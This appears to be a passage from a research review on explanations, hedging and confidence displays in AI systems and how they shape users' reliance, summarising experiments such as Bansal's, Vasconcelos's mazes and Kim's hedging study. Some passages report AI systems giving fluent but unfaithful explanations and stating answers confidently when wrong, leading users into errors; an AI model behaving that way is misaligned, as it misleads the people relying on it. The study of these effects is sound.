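An explanation can make users feel less uncertain about an AI system and help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but it may do one without the other. Liu's questionnaire measured only how uncertain people felt.

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 of them right. A user sees each answer and either follows it or gives the opposite one. The table uses invented figures.

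| | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | All answers followed | User's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64 | 10 | 74 | 74 |
| Reassuring explanation | 68 | 14 | 82 | 74 |
| Informative explanation | 68 | 6 | 74 | 82 |

The reassuring explanation leads the user to accept four more right answers and four more wrong ones, so her score stays the same. The informative explanation raises her score to 82, above the AI's own score of 80, but she follows the AI no more often than she did without an explanation. A company that measured only how often users followed the AI's advice would choose the reassuring explanation over the more useful one.

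The user's score can also mislead. Suppose an AI gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and an explanation makes the user 10 percentage points more likely to follow any of them. She would follow 8 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones, so her score would rise by 6, although she would be no better at spotting errors. Researchers have to measure separately how often people follow right advice and wrong advice to find out whether an explanation informs users.

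### Explanations with nothing in them

In a psychology experiment, Langer and colleagues asked people who were about to use a library's copying machine to let a researcher go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60% agreed. When the researcher claimed to be in a rush, 94% did. When the researcher asked to go first "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a copying machine, 93% agreed.

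Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried something similar with a mock-up of a nutrition app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people with IT backgrounds used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app suggested a salad and offered two alternatives.

Ten participants got no explanations. Another ten got placebic (uninformative) explanations, for example that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The last ten read how the app used her age, weight and height to work out what she should eat, and how certain it was of each suggestion.

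| Participants (of 10) who | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its advice | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eight people felt they had understood the algorithm after reading "placebic" explanations, which told them almost nothing about it. The real explanations did make people feel more certain, since four people who read them strongly agreed that they had understood, compared with none in the placebic group.

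With ten people per group, even the difference between no salads and four could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ .09). One of the placebic texts also contained a promise, so it wasn't empty: the user would "reach the best result" with the suggested meal, because the algorithm had calculated it. People without explanations didn't see this promise, which may have led some of the others to choose the salad. The experiment suggests that empty explanations make people more accepting, but it doesn't show that they make people accept errors, since nobody can say that the salad was a mistake.

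Some false explanations make people less likely to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people guess, with advice from an AI, whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest. Those given plausible explanations that did not reflect how the AI had decided followed it less often. People may find it easier to disagree with a specific claim about a song than with a generic phrase such as "necessary for the algorithm".

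### Feeling that one understands

People are poor judges of how well they understand things, including machines. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) studied how well people think they understand medical decisions. A conference poster by Cadario (2020) gives figures from an earlier version of the work. Participants rated how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm examines skin scans for cancer, using a seven-point scale. They then had to explain the steps and rate their understanding again.

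After people had to explain the process, their ratings of how well they understood it fell from 5.08 to 4.52 for the doctor and from 3.99 to 3.83 for the algorithm. Trying to explain it apparently made them notice how little they knew, especially about doctors. So part of AI's reputation as a black box comes from an unfair comparison, because most patients feel they could explain how a dermatologist reads a scan but couldn't actually do it.

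A brief explanation of the algorithm closed most of this gap in felt understanding. In one experiment, people who had seen a diagram of the algorithm's steps rated their understanding of it at 5.71, compared with 4.20 among those who hadn't. They were also more willing to use it, at 5.31 compared with 4.61. One version of the diagram showed the algorithm comparing a photograph of a mole with a library of harmless and cancerous moles, then classing it as low or high risk. The diagram did not show how often the algorithm was right, and it would not have helped anyone recognise a wrong result.

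The researchers also advertised a real skin-cancer app on Google. One advertisement said the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous, and the other said it checks how similar they are to cancerous moles in shape, size and colour. The longer description nearly doubled the share of viewers who clicked, from 3.29% to 6.36%.

Those extra clicks benefit users if the app is good. Cadario and colleagues point out that medical AI often outperforms human providers. Where it does, an explanation that only makes people more willing to use it will help them on average, as in the example of the user whose score rose by 6. But the same short explanation could persuade people to use a bad app just as effectively.

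Asking people whether they trust a system to the right degree doesn't show whether they do. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 people in South Korea about an AI system they had used. Those who trusted their system more were also more confident that their trust matched its performance. But someone who trusted a poor system too much could have given the same answers, and Rehman acknowledges that the survey can't show whether anyone's trust was justified.

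### Good arguments for wrong answers

Several studies reported that explanations made people's decisions more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that in almost all of these studies the AI was much better at the task than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. An explanation that merely made people defer to the AI would have raised their accuracy, and they would have been more accurate still if they had copied all of the AI's answers.

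Bansal and colleagues therefore tested explanations with an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. The 1,626 participants, about 100 in each condition, judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was highlighted words that supported the answer, and for the logic questions it was an argument of one or two sentences.

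On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. The AI alone was right 84% of the time. When people also saw highlighted words as an explanation, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations produced no reliable gain on the book reviews or logic questions either.

The average hides two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, as with the reassuring explanation in the invented table. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that most of the AI's mistakes there were so obvious that participants learned to be wary of it.

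The logic questions show how an explanation can mislead. One of the researchers condensed a test-preparation book's explanations of the correct answers, then wrote arguments for the incorrect answers in the same tone. So when the AI chose a wrong answer, participants read a competent argument for it.

The researchers also tried showing the case for the AI's second choice whenever the AI was unsure. This made people less inclined to follow doubtful advice, but it didn't make them more accurate, perhaps because someone who rejects an answer still has to find a better one. On the logic questions, 63% of participants who saw this second case still rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the answer and the confidence score, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

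Every group with AI help saw a confidence score, so these experiments measure what an explanation adds to that score. They don't show whether an explanation would help someone who saw only the AI's answer.

### Checking an answer or working it out

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people often have good reason to ignore an explanation. Users can follow the AI without effort, but checking its explanation takes work. If checking takes about as much work as solving the problem, the explanation hasn't saved them any.

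A little algebra makes the argument more exact. Suppose a right answer earns *B* cents, the AI is right with probability *a*, and checking costs effort worth *c* cents but always leads to the right answer. Following the AI earns *aB* on average and checking earns *B* − *c*, so checking is worthwhile only if:

*c* < (1 − *a*) × *B*

Suppose a right answer earns a user 50 cents and the AI is right 80% of the time. Checking the AI's answer can add at most 10 cents to her average earnings, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less than 10 cents' worth of effort. If she can solve an easy problem with 3 cents' worth of effort, she will do so with or without an explanation. If a hard problem would take 40 cents' worth, she will follow the AI unless an explanation lets her check the answer with less than 10 cents' worth. An explanation that takes 30 cents' worth of effort to follow will not change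 her decision.

The researchers tested this reasoning in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, while others read it as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its path cut through a wall. Participants could catch the mistake by following the highlighted line closely. The list contained the same information but took much more work to check.

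The table shows how much each change reduced overreliance. The intervals give the range in which the true value probably lies.

| Change | Size of maze | Fall in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Small | 0.2 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Medium | 0.9 | −0.3 to 2.1 |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Large | 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.8 |
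| Highlighted path instead of written one | Medium | 1.6 | 0.6 to 2.8 |
| Highlighted path instead of written one | Large | 1.6 | 0.7 to 2.6 |
| Bonus of 50 cents per maze instead of 1 cent | Large | 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.5 |

These figures appear to be log odds; they are not percentages. On a log-odds scale, a fall of 1.7 would take someone from following half of the AI's wrong answers to following about 15% of them.

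In the large mazes, the highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance, and people also found the right exit more often. The comparison with written directions best supports the argument that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking easier, because the two explanations differed mainly in how easy they were to check. The written directions did no better or worse than no explanation, which counts against the idea that simply having an explanation always makes people more trusting. The bonus also had the predicted effect, and in a further experiment people valued explanations more when they were easier to understand or when the maze was harder.

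It is less certain that explanations help more on harder tasks. The intervals for the three maze sizes overlap, and the one for small mazes includes the effect in large ones. Even without an explanation, people also followed wrong advice much less often in small mazes than in medium ones, so a highlighted path could remove less overreliance there.

A larger doubt is whether real explanations resemble these. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw it never followed the AI to a wrong exit. But a system that could mark its mistakes so clearly could avoid them. When a chatbot misstates a court ruling, nothing in the sentence marks the error.

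The explanations in Bansal's study may have failed because they didn't make the AI's answers much easier to check. Judging whether a short argument answers a logic question takes much the same thought as answering the question, and a reader can't tell from a few highlighted words whether a beer review becomes negative at the end.

### Reasons or the documents behind them

An AI can also show the user the material it drew on. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) compared such material with written explanations in a fact-checking experiment. An AI judged eight claims, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The 208 participants saw each verdict with a certainty score and decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

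A third of the participants got no explanation. Another third read reasons for the AI's verdict, for example that a claim about windmills misrepresented what a professor had said. The rest read what had made the AI more or less certain. Everyone could also open two documents that the AI had based its verdict on.

| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used it when it was wrong | Difference in percentage points |
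|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 |
| Reasons for the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 |

The explanations barely changed how well people told right verdicts from wrong ones (last column). Participants who read reasons for the verdict used both right and wrong verdicts slightly more often, as would happen if the reasons only reassured them, but the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

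People reported relying on the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than on any other source. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies where an AI gave links to its sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links. Warren and colleagues put the documents in the same window as the verdict, which made them much easier to check, so the difference fits the argument that people check more when checking takes less effort.

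Among participants without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that received one. Those two groups judged the verdicts about as well, so the explanations may have spared them some reading. Relying on explanations in this way could be dangerous with an AI whose summaries are less faithful to its sources.

The experiment can't show that the documents improved people's judgments, because every participant had access to them. Documents can also reassure people. The researchers had removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable.

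### Chatbots that show their reasoning

Some chatbots write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the maker can let users read them. In *Opening the black box*, Ebrahimi, Hoffmann and Schneider (2026) tested how seeing these steps affects users, in an experiment with 417 people recruited from a community of IT specialists. Participants asked a chatbot at least three questions about sustainable consumption, such as how to reduce waste at home. The chatbot showed some of them its reasoning before it answered.

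People who saw the reasoning felt much better informed. They averaged 6.05 on a seven-point scale for statements such as "I know what makes consumption sustainable", compared with 3.68 for people who didn't see it. Those who saw the reasoning also trusted the chatbot more, were more inclined to consume sustainably, felt less overloaded and worried less about their privacy.

The difference in how knowledgeable people felt was about 2.3 standard deviations, which would put the average person who saw the reasoning above about 99% of those who didn't. Few lessons of any kind have an effect that large, and participants had to chat for only three minutes. The researchers didn't test what anyone had learned, so the result shows only how informed people felt.

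The results were more modest in their own follow-up, which asked 128 people from an online panel to describe the chatbot in their own words. Those who had seen its reasoning were not reliably more likely to mention gaining useful knowledge. People also complained more about long or confusing answers from the chatbot that showed no reasoning. Displaying the reasoning should probably have drawn more of these complaints, not fewer, so the answers may have differed in some other way too.

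Displayed reasoning may also omit what shaped the answer. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be persuasive without matching the model's decision process.

### When an explanation informs

An explanation helps a user judge whether an answer is right only if explanations for wrong answers tend to be less convincing. Suppose a user of the AI that is right 80 times in 100 finds its explanations convincing for 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 90 will have explanations that convince her, and 72 of those 90 answers will be right. That is 80%, the same as for all the AI's answers, so finding an explanation convincing doesn't help her judge whether the answer is right.

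If only 30% of the wrong answers convince her, then 72 of the 78 convincing explanations belong to right answers, or 92%. Only 8 of the 22 answers with unconvincing explanations are right, so she should usually reject those. In the mazes, wrong answers were less convincing than right ones because wrong paths went through walls. This wasn't true of the logic questions, because a person had written a decent argument for every option. When a language model can write fluent reasons for whatever it has answered, its explanations are more like those for the logic questions.

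The user must also be able to see the flaw. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts tended to trust an AI's diagnostic advice even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to recognise its mistakes. That finding concerns AI advice in general, but an explanation that cites the wrong symptom will likewise alert a doctor more readily than a patient, who may take it as another reason to agree.

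Expertise helps little if people don't check the AI's answers. Checking has to be easy enough, or a mistake serious enough, to justify the effort, and people differ in how much effort they will make. In the medium mazes, the highlighted path seemed to make less difference to people who enjoy hard thinking, perhaps because they checked the AI's answers anyway. Vasconcelos and colleagues had not planned that analysis, and they found no such pattern in the large mazes, where they had predicted one.

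An explanation can help someone check an answer even if it doesn't describe how the AI found it. If an AI picks the exit to a maze, for example, a path that reaches that exit without crossing a wall proves the choice right, even if the AI guessed the exit and drew the path afterwards. But the user would learn little from such a path about how well the AI will do on the next maze. To predict that, she would need to know how the AI actually chooses exits, or how often it has been right before.

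## Whether an AI system should say how unsure it is

An accuracy score describes how often a system is right overall, but a user usually wants to know whether to believe a particular answer. A system can mark individual answers as doubtful with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", a percentage or a colour. Users could then follow the confident answers and check the rest, but the hedges may instead lead them to discount good answers along with bad ones.

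Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, while a user working alone would get 60% right. She accepts the AI's answers except where it hedges, and works out those questions herself. If the AI hedges on 15 of its 20 wrong answers and 10 of its 80 right ones, she gets 85 right, made up of 70 of the 75 answers she accepts and 15 of the 25 she works out. If it hedges on 25 answers at random, she gets only 75 right, fewer than the 80 she would have got by accepting every answer. Working out the hedged questions herself helps only if she would get more of them right than the AI does.

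Telling people how unsure an AI system is may not help them make better decisions, because questions that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes an experiment from 2020 in which people accepted an AI's advice more often when its confidence score was high. Their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases where the score was low.

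### "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of hedges in a language model's answers. The researchers asked 404 American online workers eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory. Participants could use any source, and three of the four groups also saw answers from an "AI system A", with links. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong.

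One group saw answers without hedges. For two other groups, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's unclear, but it seems like").

| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Gave the right answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
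| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right than people who saw plain answers. With impersonal hedges, both differences were in the same direction but smaller, and could be due to chance.

It is less clear whether the word "I" mattered. When Kim and colleagues compared the two wordings directly, the only reliable difference was in willingness to use the system. On single answers, the impersonal hedge seemed to reduce agreement more, from 84.7% to 70.9%. Agreement fell from 79.5% to 73.4% with the first-person hedge, a drop that could be due to chance.

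The higher scores mean that people became more selective about which answers they followed. Half of the AI's answers were right, so an equal drop in following right and wrong answers would have left scores unchanged. The hedges were random and couldn't show which answers were wrong, so they probably worked by making people check. Participants with first-person hedges reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the plain ones. A first-person hedge made them about 8 percentage points less likely to follow a wrong answer but only 3 points less likely to follow a right one. For impersonal hedges, the drops were 15 and 12 points.

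People seem to have taken extra care with unhedged answers too. The group that saw first-person hedges was right on 74% of questions with unhedged answers and 76% of those with hedged answers, compared with 64% in the group that saw only unhedged answers. Poelitz and colleagues cite the experiment as finding no gain in accuracy, but that is true only when comparing hedged and unhedged answers within the same group.

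The people without any AI did best, but this reflects the AI's answers more than the effect of hedges. On the questions the AI got wrong, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 33% for people who saw its answers without hedges. Hedges only partly closed this gap, because people still followed about half of the wrong answers that opened with one. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, which gives a company competing for users a reason to leave them out.

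### Percentages and frequencies

A user can learn more from a confidence percentage than from "I'm not sure" if the percentage is calibrated, meaning that answers labelled 90% are right 90% of the time. Zukerman and Maruf (2024), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models*, asked 86 people about an AI that predicted which residents of a retirement village were at risk of heart disease. Participants rated how likely they were to accept each prediction before and after seeing how confident the AI was.

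Telling participants that the AI was 90% confident raised acceptance by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and telling them it was 65% confident lowered acceptance by a quarter to half a point. A prediction that is right 65% of the time is still better than a coin toss, so participants had apparently assumed that the AI was more than 65% confident.

Some participants also read a frequency, such as 180 correct predictions for 200 similar residents. People who saw only one format reacted much the same whether it was a percentage or a frequency, but the 29 who saw both strongly preferred frequencies. Among those who saw only frequencies, a record based on 200 residents raised acceptance and one based on 20 lowered it, although the percentages were the same on average. This may be because people care how well the odds are known, but the group that saw both formats did not show the effect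 reliably. The researchers made up the percentages, so the study can't show whether seeing them helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) did test this in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, with 50 people who judged whether 15 moles were cancerous. Participants judged each mole before and after seeing the AI's answer, which was right for 12 of the moles. When they had disagreed with the AI, higher AI confidence made them more likely to switch to its answer, but only if the confidence was shown as a frequency. Percentages made no detectable difference, whether calibrated or not. Zukerman and Maruf may have found an effect of percentages because they asked for a new rating immediately after showing the number, which would have drawn attention to it.

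No format stopped people from switching to wrong answers. They switched in 8 of 18 cases with no confidence information and in 12 of 21 with frequencies. One reason is that the AI was sometimes confident when it was wrong. Its original confidence score was 94% for a cancerous mole that it classed as benign, and 86% of participants had classified that mole correctly on their own. Anyone who paid closer attention to the AI's confidence would have been more likely to give up a correct answer. The evidence for frequencies is also weak, because only about a dozen people saw each format.

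### Where the hedges fall

Poelitz and colleagues tested how much it matters which answers an AI hedges. They used recordings of a puzzle in which a person told an AI which piece to place but couldn't see the AI's 24 similar-looking pieces. The AI often took the wrong piece and replied vaguely. 210 people read these exchanges and chose whether to accept each move or step in, for example by asking the AI to explain. About 36% of the moves were right.

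| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| The same, with hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| The same, with hedges where the AI was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% | 9.9 |
| The original message and the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.7 |

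With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A precise description helped because people could compare the piece with the instruction. It helped further to hedge on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. People who saw these hedges judged the moves about as well as people who could see the board.

But the researchers needed the answer key to place those hedges. When they used the AI's own uncertainty instead, much of the benefit disappeared. People may have done worse than with the description alone, though that difference could be chance. Of the 42 moves hedged this way, 29 (69%) were wrong. About 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedging at random would have worked nearly as well. People accepted the 13 right moves 49% of the time with the hedge and 87% of the time without it.

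The AI's confidence was about right on average. When the researchers asked it to divide its belief among the pieces, it gave an average probability of 55% to the piece it had placed, and it was right 53% of the time. But a system that gave every answer the same 53% would also be well calibrated, and its user would not learn which answers to check. Given one right move and one wrong one, the AI was more confident in the right one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the moves used in the experiment, it was more confident in the right one no more often than guessing would predict.

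Vague instructions made the AI more uncertain, as they should. Adding look-alike pieces raised its error rate from 19% to 50% but barely raised its uncertainty, because it often chose a look-alike almost as confidently as the correct piece. A user who relied on its hedges would have had little warning of these mistakes.

### Trust in the system and use of an answer

Some experiments find that stating uncertainty changes what people do, while others find no effect on trust. In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) had 240 people predict health insurance costs with help from an AI. They compared uncertainty from randomness in the data with uncertainty from gaps in what the model had learned. Telling people about either kind made them rely on the AI less than telling them about none, and the drop was larger for randomness. But it also made them slightly more satisfied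 and made the system seem slightly more useful.

If the two kinds of uncertainty were equally large, people had more reason to turn away from the model when it lacked knowledge than when outcomes varied randomly, but they did the opposite. A user may know something the model has not learned, but can't predict random variation any better than the model can. The result resembles Dietvorst and Bharti's finding that people abandon even the best possible algorithm when outcomes are hard to predict.

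Kellij and Kerstholt, in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, found that telling people about a chatbot's uncertainty did not reliably change how much they trusted it. They showed 606 Dutch speakers a two-minute video in which a first responder asked a chatbot about a burning building. Some participants first read that the chatbot was about 75% reliable. Others read this and also saw the chatbot's statements in dark blue (about 75% certain) or light blue (about 25% certain). Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.7 to 4.8 in these groups and about 4.95 among people who had read nothing about reliability. The information also had no reliable effect on whether people said they would send a team into the building.

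Much of this may be because the information added little to what people already assumed, and because many people missed or forgot it. People who were shown nothing about reliability guessed that the chatbot was about 69% reliable, close to the stated figure of 75%. Only 51% of those who were shown the figure, and 62% of those who were also shown the colours, remembered receiving any information about reliability.

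A questionnaire about trust can miss an effect of hedging on behaviour. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges made people agree with the AI less but did not change their beliefs about its ability and honesty. This is reasonable, because a system that admits doubt about one answer deserves less reliance on that answer but not necessarily less trust overall.

Kellij and Kerstholt suggest that the effects may have been weaker because their participants watched a chatbot instead of using it. But people in the puzzle experiment also only read recordings, and hedges changed their judgments a great deal. However, the puzzle participants judged each move separately, while Kellij and Kerstholt's participants rated the chatbot as a whole after the video.

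The stakes could also matter, but none of these comparisons tests that. Although one scenario involved a burning building, nothing happened to participants who made a poor choice. Kim's participants earned the same $5 however many questions they got right. To find out whether people heed hedges more when mistakes have worse consequences, researchers would have to vary both the consequences and the hedges in the same experiment.

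### Drivers and their earnings

In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) studied people who had real income at stake. For up to seven days, 51 ride-hailing and delivery drivers in four American cities used a tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. The researchers did not emphasise that the tool used AI, so the results may be partly about forecasts in general.

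The basic version showed average earnings for the week and for each hour. A second version replaced the weekly average with daily ones. A third added optimistic and pessimistic figures to the averages, based on the 90th and 10th percentiles of past earnings. The last version showed the same ranges but replaced "you will earn" with "a driver following this schedule will earn" on average. The researchers call this hedging, though it also makes the estimate less personal.

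| Version | Trust before use (1–5) | Daily trust (1–5) | Chance of continuing to rely on the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly average | 3.34 | 3.16 | 32% |
| Daily averages | 3.63 | 3.08 | 60% |
| Ranges | 4.18 | 3.52 | 50% |
| Ranges with hedged wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 59% |

The last two columns are model estimates for drivers whose earnings had fallen short. Drivers who saw ranges trusted the tool more at the start than those who saw only a weekly average. Chen and colleagues had expected ranges to lower trust by showing how wrong the estimates could be. Adding hedged wording to the ranges removed this advantage, and daily trust was lower than with ranges alone. But drivers who saw hedged ranges were more likely to keep relying on the tool than drivers who saw the weekly average.

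Perhaps drivers expected less of the hedged version, so a bad day gave them less reason to stop relying on it. The evidence for this is weak. Each version had only about 13 drivers, and only 33 of the 51 completed all seven days. Chen and colleagues also counted anyone who didn't fill in the next day's survey as having stopped relying on the tool, even if the driver was just tired of surveys. By the end of the trial, trust did not differ reliably between the versions.

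An AI system's results mattered more consistently than its wording. Drivers were about 21 percentage points more likely to continue after a day when they felt they had earned at least as much as the tool estimated. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people's acceptance of an AI's advice depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the AI's stated confidence.

A range also lets users focus on the number they prefer. Three of the four interviewed drivers who had seen ranges said they had focused to some extent on the optimistic figure. One of these three lost trust in the tool partly because the pessimistic figure seemed too low to believe.

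### An AI that never hedges

One proposed reason language models sound confident by default is that they are trained on human ratings, which may penalise expressions of uncertainty. In Poelitz and colleagues' tests, three OpenAI models asked for clarification on only 3.5% to 16.7% of the instructions when they were given a puzzle as images.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants in all, on how an AI's answers affect users. The researchers asked participants six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and let them decline to answer any of them. They chose these questions because the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong.

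In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions. With AI advice, people declined only 6% and 3%. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people gave right answers 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it. The AI must therefore have led some people to abandon answers they would have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people averaged 30 on a 100-point scale without AI and 76 with it.

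Three of the experiments also tested incentives. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. Under this rule, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above one half. The table shows results from the experiment in which the researchers repeated the rule with every question.

| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
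|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

Money made people more cautious with the AI. They asked for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3, and got more answers right. They also declined slightly more often, but still far less often than people without AI. In another experiment, everyone saw the advice automatically. Money still doubled the share of right answers, from 7% to 14%, which suggests that people overrode the advice more often.

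Even so, they followed the AI far too much. Based on the figures in the table, people with AI and money at stake were wrong about 76% of the time and so lost roughly 6 cents per question, compared with about half a cent for people without AI. Both groups would have done better by declining every question. Having money at stake also reduced the AI's effect on confidence, though people with AI were still almost twice as confident as those without it (74 compared with 38).

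The questions were unusual, and newer models often answered most of them correctly. Declining less often would be sensible with an AI that is usually right. But participants had little way of knowing whether their AI was usually right, since it showed no doubt when it was wrong.

None of the participants saw hedged advice, so the experiments don't show that hedges would have made people more willing to say "I don't know". Kim's results suggest that hedges would have helped somewhat, though many people would still have followed the wrong answers. Deciding which answers to hedge would also have been easy in these experiments, because almost every answer was wrong. It is harder when a system is right most of the time and only a few answers need a hedge.

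## How people decide what an AI system is and how to treat it

Even when a chatbot shows exactly how sure it is of an answer, its user may wonder whether to thank it, confide in it or feel hurt by it. People rarely have this doubt about a colleague or a household appliance, but a chatbot talks like a person even though it is a product. Researchers have two main accounts of how people respond. One is that people apply their social habits to machines without thinking about it. The other is that they attribute a mind to a machine because they can't otherwise make sense of what it does.

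### Social habits without reflection

In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers, were polite to them and returned their favours. They concluded that people do this "mindlessly", an idea they took from Langer, and argued that a belief that computers have feelings could not explain the results.

The best-known of these experiments, published in 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. People tend to give kinder answers when an interviewer asks about himself than when someone else asks about him. Stanford students read 20 facts about American life on a computer that acted as a tutor, then took a test, after which the computer displayed praise for its own teaching. Ten students rated the tutor on the same computer, and ten rated it on an identical computer in another room. Those who used the same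 computer rated the tutor more favourably, with an average of 5.6 on the researchers' index compared with 4.5.

Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves thought that experience would not weaken such responses. They reasoned that people evolved to react automatically to social behaviour because, for most of human history, only living creatures behaved socially, and that a few decades of computing could hardly change that. Heyselaar (2023) tested this in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. ("CASA" stands for "computers are social actors", the usual name for the theory.) The study repeated the experiment with 132 people, and this time both groups averaged 5.7.

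The original difference was about 1.6 standard deviations, judging from the published test statistic. The new data rule out a difference larger than about 0.3, but not a smaller one. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially only to technology that is new to them. The students of the early 1990s used computers for email and word processing and had probably never used one that praised itself. Alternatively, people today may assume that two computers share data, in which case they might have been polite on both. The first experiment was also so small that it could have greatly exaggerated the effect.

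The 1994 tutor never used the word "I" or called anyone by name, whereas modern chatbots apologise, joke and ask how the user's day went. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that we should expect people to still respond socially to chatbots, because chatbots give them much more to respond to and are still fairly new. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* provides some evidence for this. It repeated a 2019 experiment and found that human-like wording still made a chatbot feel more like somebody, although the effects were generally smaller than in the original.

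People don't transfer all their social habits to machines. In *One size fits all?* (2026), participants did not show robots the same consideration they showed humans in a task designed to measure it, even after the researchers adapted the task to robots. The habits people do transfer aren't always kind, since some users insult their AI assistants. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* points out that an insult doesn't hurt the assistant, so the main worry is that users might go on to treat people the same way. It is unclear whether they do.

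### Seeing a mind in an unpredictable machine

In the second account, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) argue in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* that people who can't predict a machine interpret it using what they know best, which is how people think. On this account, they do so because they want to be competent in their surroundings, the same motive that Aquilino and colleagues used to argue for explaining medical AI.

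In one experiment, 32 people rated how far each of 30 robotic gadgets had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. Every participant saw half of the gadgets described as predictable and half as unpredictable. One gadget was Clocky, an alarm clock that reacts when its owner presses the snooze button. Some participants read that the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on the owner. Others read that it would do one or the other, and that the owner could not choose which.

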